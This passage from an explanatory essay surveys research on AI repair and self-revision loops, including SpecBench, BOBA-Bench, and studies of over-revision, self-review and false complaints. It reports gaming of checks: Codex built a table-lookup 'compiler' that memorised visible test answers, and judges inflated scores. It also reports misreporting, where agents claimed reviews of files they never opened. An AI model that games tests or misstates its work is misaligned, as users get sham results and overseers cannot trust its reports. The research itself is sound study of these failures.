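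A repair loop for prose has no tests to run, so another model usually evaluates the revisions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied such a loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment now matters mainly for its design.

The researchers started from 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. Both copies had the same written criteria, and the process ran for five rounds. The judge and the writer each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

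Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each essay by the same criteria. They saw one essay at a time without its history, and nobody scored two essays from the same series. As a control, another copy of the model scored the essays, also without seeing their history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters roughly agreed on the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising together only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or declined towards the end.

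One printed example shows how an essay can satisfy a complaint without getting better. In the essay, a student describes winning over a reluctant speaking team, states the lesson about leadership, and ends with a joke about the team's success. The judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The writer added two sentences after the joke saying that it had shaped the student's leadership, and the judge raised the score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the writer returned the same text and the judge lowered the score to 8, so single scores are noisy.

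The gap was clear when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed less of the effect, and the human scores for its later essays went up.

The control judge was the same model as the writer, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues' suggestion that the writer and the judge fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model therefore can't be the full explanation. If a judge simply became more generous after seeing its own advice followed, a judge that saw three rounds should have scored too generously even when the writer saw only one, but the gap in that case wasn't significant.

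Selection can't explain the result either, because the loop ran for five rounds regardless of the scores and kept every revision. The gap must have come from how the model wrote or judged when it could see the earlier rounds, so this is a separate way for a loop to address the complaint instead of the goal.

### Visible and hidden tests in larger programs

*SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI published in May 2026, tests newer coding agents on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents build these programs from scratch, which isn't strictly repair, but they work in a repair loop. They run the visible tests, see which ones fail, and revise, so each failing test acts as a complaint.

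The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. The written specification tells the agent that people will use the features together. The researchers measure the difference between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

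and call it the reward hacking gap.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to work on next. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size is a weak predictor (R² = 0.21).

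The clearest case of selection comes from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This second "compiler", which recognised each test program and returned the stored answer, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The loop selected it for its higher visible score.

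The model wrote a cheat, which selection alone doesn't explain. The loop then discarded honest work in favour of the cheat, and would have done so even if the table had come from a random search.

Such cheats were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had brought in. The researchers don't think this was deliberate.

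The typical gap never closed with more rounds of search, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier version of the study, printed with the paper, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. But the real measure was how fast a whole model trained. A faster component may make no difference to that if it was never the bottleneck, so calling all of these cases reward hacking is too harsh.

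### Ignorance or a wrong target

A model may write a patch that misses the cause only because it didn't know the cause. The *SpecBench* gap could also reflect a lack of skill. Hidden tests that combine features are harder than visible tests of single features, so even a programmer trying to meet the whole specification would probably do worse on the hidden tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were the cause.

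The researchers came close to testing this when they added combined tests to the visible set. If a narrow target caused the whole gap, a broader one should have closed it. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work but previously had no reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. In those cases, the agents probably couldn't make the features work together, whatever the target.

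Missing tests explain another case in the same paper better than ignorance does. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 valid C programs as its tests. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. But it also accepted programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. These errors account for almost all of its 14.5-point gap. Counting arguments is much easier than most of what the compiler already did, so the model most likely omitted the check because no test covered it. The human supervisors didn't catch the omission either.

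Often the two explanations work together. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens the tests in SWE-bench, describes a task from the web framework Django. A correct fix has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches that left out the conversion passed. SWE-bench doesn't show its tests to the models, so they are unlikely to have tailored their patches to this one. They probably didn't account for passwords in any other form. A repair loop that stopped when this test passed would still have accepted all 25 patches.

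A model may therefore write an unsound patch out of ignorance, but the patch stays in place because of the stopping rule. A better rule would help more when the model can fix more of the complaints. In the invented example with equally difficult complaints, a strict check raised the number of sound fixes after five rounds from 39 to 67 per 100. In the second version of the example, where the model can't fix half the complaints, the number rises only from 29 to 46. If the model can't fix any of them, a strict check produces no sound fixes, but it leaves the complaints open, so the user knows that the flaws are still there.

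It is harder to show that a narrow target makes a model write worse patches. The results with broader visible tests support this claim for the database task but not for most of the others. A proper test for repair would have to change the target while keeping the model and the flaw the same.

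## The view that the trouble is unchecked work

Cuadron and Gupta mainly blame unnoticed mistakes that agents then build on. If they are right, telling an agent that its work is wrong should be enough for it to fix many of its mistakes, whereas more complaints should produce more bad patches if loops go wrong because the model aims to satisfy the complaint, which is the wrong target.

### Twenty requests in a row

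To see what happens when nobody complains, Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark called BOBA-Bench. It consists of 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They made and ran the chains in five steps:

1. They went through each project's history and grouped consecutive commits until a group changed both tests and code. A group became a request if its new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.
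2. A language model described the required behaviour from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different companies compared the description with the tests, and models rewrote it until all three accepted it.
3. The researchers joined 20 consecutive requests into a chain and confirmed that the developers' own changes passed every test at every step.
4. An agent received the first request, worked on the code, ran whatever tests it liked, and submitted the result.
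5. A separate program ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent learned nothing about the result, and the next request opened a new conversation on the code as the agent had left it.

About 62% of the requests involved adding a function or class, so this part of the study is more about extending programs than repairing them.

A chain is complete if the final program passes every hidden test. The ten models completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents broke at least one passing test in 22.9% to 42.8% of attempts, depending on the model.

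Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of requests that agents complete one at a time. But a long chain would produce most of that drop anyway. An agent with an independent 0.95 chance of getting each request right would get all 20 right with a chance of

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

In the experiment, just under 40% of attempts completed all 20 requests without a failure. The first failure in a chain always happens in a program that has passed every hidden test so far, so no earlier mistake that the tests could detect can have caused it. Unchecked mistakes can only do harm after that point, and they often stayed in the program, since only 27% of the tests that failed at some step ever passed again.

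### What the agents broke

In Cuadron and Gupta's test results, agents' first failures were more often a failure to do what the new request asked than a break in what already worked. In 55.6% of the 1,645 first failures, the agent failed only the new request's tests, in 38.5% it broke only earlier ones, and in 5.9% it did both. Cuadron and Gupta call regressions the most common first failure because they count by cause. They had a model label the cause of each first failure, and it labelled 44% as regressions. That was more than any other single cause because the labels split the remaining failures among several causes, such as missed requirements and wrong logic.

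Agents mostly broke their own work. In 85% of the first failures that included a regression, at least one broken test came from an earlier request in the same chain. For example, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators to a Python library for command-line programs, each of which registered a command. A decorator is a label above a function that changes what the function does. The next request was to let programmers stack all three on one function. In its new conversation, the agent looked for older behaviour to preserve and saw that the decorators dated from the latest commit, which was its own. It concluded there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. The stacked form worked, but a decorator used alone no longer registered anything.

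In another chain, Claude Fable 5 only had to add a function that writes lists. When it ran the project's tests, two tests of the code for writing dictionaries failed. The code was correct, but the tests were out of date and still checked for a colon that had been removed to meet earlier requests. The agent put the colon back, which made the visible tests pass but undid part of two earlier requests.

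The benchmark's design was partly responsible for that problem. Agents were told not to change tests and could not see the updated versions. Developers would normally commit updated tests along with the change. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the project, the success rate on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. BOBA-Bench may therefore overstate how much agents break in a project with good, current tests.

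The tests also caused some of the failures. A second model re-ran the doubtful cases and classified 795 of all 4,787 failed requests, about 17%, as having a hidden test that was stricter than the description or conflicted with it. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured one form of this problem in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 tasks, a test depended on a name or file path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Ding found almost no such tasks in benchmarks whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Cuadron and Gupta screened their tasks, but with models that could see the hidden tests, and no human has yet reviewed the descriptions.

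The results may not apply to other languages, or to large programs, since half the projects had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain began. Fixed tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or does what a user wanted. The ten models include GPT-6 Astra but not newer public ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so current failure rates may be lower.

### Agent code and unchecked code

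An agent might do badly late in a chain because code written by agents is hard to build on, even when it is correct. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a program, one written by its developers and one by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its tests passed. Across eleven models, agents did on average 1 point worse on agent code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. The comparison included only programs that the agent eventually got right, which may favour agent code.

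The researchers then let agents continue from a request they had wrongly submitted as complete. The table gives the share of next requests that failed their own tests, excluding failures the agent inherited.

| Model | After a passed request | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
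| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The first two columns exaggerate the harm, because hard requests tend to follow each other. The last column corrects for this, since the agent attempts the same requests on a program without the mistake. The remaining difference is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. Fable 5's 9 points could be due to chance.

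When the next request didn't touch the failed request's code, the differences were 26, 21 and 14 points. This fits the explanation less well, because the harm should be smaller there if agents fail by building on the mistake. The intervals are very wide, so this may be noise, but the experiment doesn't show how the mistake causes the later failure.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in work consisting entirely of bug fixes. Agents solved 58.9% of bugs when the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs were in place, but 36.5% when working on top of their own earlier fixes. Some of those fixes were incomplete. In one project, the agent changed the two files named in the bug report but left out three supporting changes, which caused a later test to fail. Other fixes were disruptive. One agent rewrote three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug involving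 two of those files failed. The study doesn't separate correct agent fixes from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the decline came from agents building on their own work or from errors in that work.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did control for this and got a less favourable result for agent code. They removed the bodies of some functions from a program, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to fix a real issue on top of either the rewritten or the original code. In the worst case, its solve rate was 13.1 percentage points lower on agent code. For bug fixes, the average drop was about 4 points.

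Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which could explain some of the disagreement. Their analysis suggests another reason. Small changes in how agent code validated input and handled errors were the best predictors of failure, while standard measures of complexity explained little. Tests can miss such changes, so code that counts as verified may still contain mistakes. If so, the two studies disagree more about how much their tests caught than about agent code.

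### Models as their own checkers

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before submitting their work on 97% of requests. But submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents test what they wrote instead of what was requested.

But agents sometimes submit work without fixing a failure that appeared in their own test output. In at least 43 of a sample of 300 failed requests, a test that failed in the hidden check had also appeared in the agent's output, where its last reported result was a failure.

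The models did no better at reviewing finished work. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing which model had written it, and they could write and run tests. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would have given.

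Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. Since they didn't know who wrote each implementation, they probably misread the descriptions in the same way when reviewing as when writing.

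This test was hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as complete, often after it had passed the agent's own tests, so obvious errors would seldom have remained. Faulty hidden tests may also have lowered the scores, but not by much. Even if 17% of the implementations labelled wrong met their descriptions, a perfect reviewer would still have scored about 92%.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, gave models a related task, finding the first mistake in a long agent run. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs on other computer tasks. But a much smaller model did better than all six after the researchers trained it on mistakes that people had marked. Using it to choose among several attempts raised success on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%. Poor reviewing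 therefore seems to result partly from a lack of training.

Carelessness may also play a part. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file.

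### What one complaint repairs

If agents and reviewers both miss the mistakes, someone else has to point them out. Cuadron and Gupta tested minimal feedback. When the agent failed a request, they told it that external verification had failed and that it should fix the program, but not what was wrong. The agent had one round to repair its work before the next request.

They first sent the message within the conversation in which the agent had made the mistake. The five models repaired between 29.4% (Kimi K3) and 45.4% (GPT-6 Astra) of their failed requests. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. That comparison overstates the benefit of repair, because the mistakes that agents fixed were probably the easier ones. Across all cases, repaired or not, the message lowered the failure rate on the next request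 by 6 to 11 percentage points. Restarting the conversation without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the message itself.

The second experiment covered all ten models and followed the benchmark's usual procedure. After each of the first 19 requests, the agent got a repair round if its code failed the hidden tests for the requests so far. Each round started a new conversation with the description of the failed request and the same message.

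| Model | Chains complete, no message | Chains complete, with message | Chains with a broken test, no message | Chains with a broken test, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
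| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

Completion rose for every model, by 1 to 22 points, and the average went from 51% to 59%. The share of chains in which a passing test broke also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points. Taken individually, three of the ten gains in completion and six of the ten increases in breakage are small enough to be chance, but all ten models moved in the same direction on both measures. Complaints therefore led agents both to repair mistakes and to do new damage, as predicted.

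Without the message, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 both completed about 46% of chains. With it, GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 gained 1. Missing checks can't be the whole problem for GPT-5.6, since accurate complaints barely helped it.

In this setting, the share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%. These are percentages of tests, while the first experiment's 29.4–45.4% is a percentage of requests, so the figures can't be compared to tell which setting led to more repairs.

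### Repeating the complaint or naming the test

When a complaint doesn't lead to a fix, the user can repeat it or give more detail. Cuadron and Gupta compared these two options within continuing conversations. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its failed requests after one bare message, 47.6% after four, and 53.9% after eight. Kimi K3's rates were 31.1%, 52.6%, and 58.7%. Most of the gain came in the first four rounds, which matters for deciding when to stop a loop. GPT-5.6 used a median of 78 model calls on mistakes it never repaired.

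When the message instead included the names of the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46.4% and Kimi K3 46.8% in a single round. One round with test names was therefore about as effective as three rounds of bare messages. The name of a test can point the agent to the feature that failed, while a bare message gives it no reason to doubt any particular part of its work.

With repairs in new conversations, the advantage was larger. Cuadron and Gupta had complete results for two models:

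| Model | Message | Failures repaired in one round | Rounds that broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | bare | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | test named | 44.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | bare | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | test named | 37.1% | 12.6% |

The repair rates are low partly because a failure is counted again after each request until it is repaired. Even after four rounds of the bare message, Opus 5.5 had repaired only 28.8% of its failures and GPT-6.1 only 14.4%, far less than after one round with the test named.

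Agents also broke more when they were told the test's name, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to larger changes. Relative to the number of repairs, though, they broke less. Opus 5.5 broke something in 27 rounds for every 100 repairs when it was given the test's name and in 43 when it wasn't. For GPT-6.1 the figures were 34 and 39. A more specific complaint therefore seems to produce a better ratio of repairs to damage, at least for these two models.

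A named test covers less than the whole request, so agents might have written patches that satisfy only that test. The agents saw the test's name but not its code, which limits how closely they could tailor a patch to it. But Cuadron and Gupta judged the repair with the same test, so a patch that handled only the tested input would have counted as a full repair.

### False alarms and damage to sound work

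Real complaints are sometimes wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta also sent the failure message after some correct submissions. In continuing conversations, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra left the work passing in about 98% of the rounds that followed these false alarms. With only accurate messages, GPT-5.6 had completed 60 chains out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 64. With a false alarm after one correct submission in ten, they completed 58 and 64. With a false alarm after every second correct submission, they completed 47 and 53, only slightly more than the 44 and 49 they completed without any messages.

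The agents almost always changed correct work when told it was flawed. GPT-5.6 resubmitted it unchanged in 1.4% of these false alarms and GPT-6 Astra in 0.7%, and in nearly all other cases they edited it without breaking a test. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers accidentally left files containing the schedule of false alarms where the agents could read them, and GPT-5.6 read at least one in 13% to 19% of attempts. In that version, it resubmitted unchanged work in 11.3% of false alarms overall, but in only 1.2% in attempts where it hadn't read the files. This suggests that the model could leave correct work alone when it had evidence that the complaint was false, but otherwise almost always trusted the complaint.

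False alarms did more harm when the repair took place in a new conversation. The table compares how often agents broke a passing test in these rounds and in ordinary requests. The figures for ordinary requests are the share of graded requests with a regression. A dash marks runs that had not finished.

| Model | Ordinary request | False alarm, one correct submission in ten | False alarm, one in two |
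|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.7% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 7.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 3.3% | 11.4% | – |

All five models broke working behaviour more often after a false complaint than during ordinary work. The size of the difference is uncertain, because each figure in the middle column comes from only 140 to 169 rounds. The comparison also slightly favours ordinary work, because in the repair rounds the tests for the request just completed can break too. But the program had no known fault when the repair rounds began, so an unnoticed mistake is unlikely to explain the damage.

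Cuadron and Gupta themselves attribute the extra breakage to lost context, since an agent that repairs its work in a new conversation has to work out again what it built and why. Some of their results support this. When one in ten correct submissions was followed by a false alarm, GPT-5.6 broke its work in 2.0% of rounds in the original conversation and 7.0% in a new one. But at that rate GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in both (3.8% and 3.5%), and it did worse in a new conversation only when false alarms were more frequent (1.6% and 4.0%). Keeping the conversation also made little difference to the agents that Jin and colleagues tested, which solved 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% without it. Those agents were moving on to a new bug, though, and the old conversation may matter less for that than for repairing the same work.

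The number of repair rounds also matters, because each one is another chance to break something. GPT-6.1 went through 1,155 rounds in its 280 chains, about four per chain. Even if a repair were no riskier than an ordinary request, more rounds would leave more chains with a broken test.

Part of the damage fits Cuadron and Gupta's view, because nobody checked the repairs before the next request arrived. A supervisor with the hidden tests could have reverted any repair that broke a passing test. They tried neither this nor giving agents a map of the tests that a change puts at risk. Either might have reduced the damage, but the lack of checks doesn't explain why agents so readily rewrite code that already works.

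## The view that revising sound work does the damage

Agents in BOBA-Bench almost always edited correct work after a false alarm. Wang-Lin and colleagues think a request to look for bugs is enough to prompt such edits, even without a false alarm. Revision can help only when the work is flawed, and it may damage work that is already sound. If this view is right, the same model with the same instructions could improve one set of programs and damage another, depending on how many already worked.

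### The break-even point

Suppose that a share $q$ of a set of programs is correct, and a model revises each program once. The *repair rate* $\alpha$ is the chance that a revision makes a wrong program right. The *damage rate* $\beta$ is the chance that it makes a right program wrong. Revision adds $(1-q)\alpha$ to the share of correct programs and takes away $q\beta$, so the share changes by

$$\Delta q = (1-q)\,\alpha - q\,\beta.$$

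Setting this to zero gives the threshold

$$q^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

If the share of correct programs is below $q^{*}$, another revision raises it on average. If it is above $q^{*}$, another revision lowers it.

A hypothetical model repairs 30% of wrong programs and breaks only 2% of right ones. If it revises 1,000 programs, of which 950 work, it repairs 15 of the 50 wrong ones and breaks 19 of the right ones, so the share that work falls from 95% to 94.6%. The threshold above which this model's revisions do more harm than good is 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. If only 500 of the programs had worked, the same model would have repaired 150 and broken 10.

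Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that Liu and Meng reached it independently. Revision breaks even when the repair rate is $q/(1-q)$ times the damage rate, where $q$ is the share of the work that is already right. The repair rate must therefore be 3 times the damage rate when 75% of the work is right, and 19 times when 95% is. At 95%, a model that breaks more than one in 19 correct programs does net harm even if it repairs every incorrect one. As first drafts improve, revision becomes more likely to do net harm unless the damage rate also falls.

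The mistakes that remain in a better draft may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. These are old models, but if the pattern is general, $\alpha$ falls as $q$ rises, so the threshold drops as the work improves toward it.

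The equation is true by definition for work graded both before and after revision. It can predict results on new work only if the two rates stay the same, and Reitich found that they often don't. In one experiment, the model Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which passed their tests, and broke 28. When the prompt also included material written by another model, it broke 100 of the same 357. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Rates measured on a mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems predicted accuracy on a similar mix to within about 1 point, but missed by 7 points on average when all the problems had the same difficulty.

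Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many right answers a model spoiled and how many wrong ones it repaired. Reitich cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its answers. It could have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired none of the 9 wrong ones, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9, or anything in between.

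### A loop with no tests and no memory

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the two rates for programs. They chose 20 problems from programming competitions and 40 solutions to each, some correct and some not, with a median length of about 40 lines. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, each ran the repair loop on these programs without seeing test results or a record of earlier rounds. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the hidden tests (23 on average).

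The models revised in two ways. In the first, the model named the most important bug, if there was one, and replaced the lines responsible. In the second, it wrote out the whole file again. The table gives the rates when the model always chose its most probable next word, so that the same program always led to the same revision. The thresholds are calculated from the rates.

| Model and method | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Threshold |
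|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, single edits | wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole file | correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, single edits | correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen, single edits | wrong | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | wrong | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

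Each rate covers every revision in a run, so a program that started correct counts towards the repair rate once the model has broken it. The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Gemini rewriting whole files that started out wrong, where the difference could be due to chance. By these figures, blind revision with single edits would fix more programs than it broke only if more than four-fifths of them were broken to begin with.

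When the researchers added some randomness to the models' word choice, single edits still broke between 19% and 39% of correct programs per round. The damage rate for whole-file rewrites fell to 1.6% or less, and the repair rate to 0.8% or less. Those runs could last 100 rounds, and many of the later rounds probably changed little.

The table also shows that the equation describes such a loop only roughly. The equation assumes that the chance of repair depends on whether the program is wrong now, not on how it became wrong. But when Gemini rewrote whole files, its repair rate was 10.1% in runs that began with a wrong program and 4.0% in runs that began with a correct one. With single edits, the rate was higher in runs that began with a correct program, perhaps because a model that has broken a program with one edit can repair it by reversing that edit.

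Many runs never settled on one version of the program. In one, Gemini changed the formula for the length of a domain name from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Without a memory of earlier rounds, it would have gone on doing this forever. Both times, it explained its edit by objecting to the formula that the program did *not* contain, and then put that formula in. Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites did. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one, so whether the final program worked depended only on when the loop stopped.

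Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often has one correct way of writing a given program. If it can rewrite the whole file, it produces that version. If it can change only a few lines at a time, it keeps editing a different but equally correct program to match that version, and the half-converted program fails. They didn't test this, but it would explain why smaller edits did more damage.

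### The urge to edit

The same researchers looked inside Qwen for the source of its complaints. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over programs to which it assigned at least a 90% probability of having a bug, then subtracted the average over programs to which it assigned at least a 90% probability of having none. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model runs is called *steering*.

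Steering changed how readily Qwen reported faults. It criticized a correct "Hello, World!" program for using a "deprecated namespace" when the direction was added, and judged a program that printed "Hello, Word!" to be correct when the direction was subtracted. In the repair loop, subtracting the direction stopped all editing, so Qwen broke no correct programs and repaired no wrong ones.

This direction tracks what the model believes about a program, because the researchers sorted the programs by the model's own verdicts. It may therefore be of limited use as a remedy. The threshold depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so a control that lowers both in proportion would reduce the damage and the good the model does without changing the threshold. The model would have to get better at telling sound programs from flawed ones to raise it.

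### Second thoughts about answers

Researchers have measured the same two rates more often in question answering, where a model answers, reviews its answer without any new information, and answers again. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this with 29 models whose weights are public. Reviewing lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim, it did so for 9 of 26. Four of the cases show how the starting point matters:

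| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Threshold | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |

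The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet it gained 25 points because it had few right answers to lose. The larger one started above its threshold and lost accuracy.

The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 of the models five instructions for reviewing the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the model to reconsider led to more corrections and more new errors, but the new errors increased faster. The study leaves out the leading commercial models, and its procedure varied from model to model, so the individual results are more useful than a ranking.

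Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied why revision makes right answers wrong, using *MatSciBench*, their benchmark of 1,340 questions from university materials science textbooks. Five models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered the questions that had no images, looked for problems in their answers, then revised them. Revision made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the 342, the model had "corrected" a fault that wasn't there. Most of the rest involved excessive concern with rounding, new calculation errors or muddled knowledge.

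The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The equation predicts this order if the two rates are similar across the three groups, because on easy questions a model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The models also often repeated their wrong answers, which accounted for 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong.

The result of revising depends on more than the starting accuracy, however. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had people and models revise answers under the same conditions. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, people without special expertise averaged 83.0% at first and 88.0% after revising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 82.9% and fell to 81.5%. Across the study's tasks, people changed fewer answers than the models did, and more of their changes were improvements.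 The models made helpful and harmful changes at similar rates. These models are also old, but the comparison shows that a reviser can start with 83% right and still gain five points without new information.

Some models also manage this when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that revision helped on every benchmark they tried, averaged over five models. It helped most on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver has to find values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100% on this puzzle, correcting every wrong answer and spoiling no right ones. If $\beta$ is zero, the threshold is 100%, so revision can't do harm however good the first draft was.

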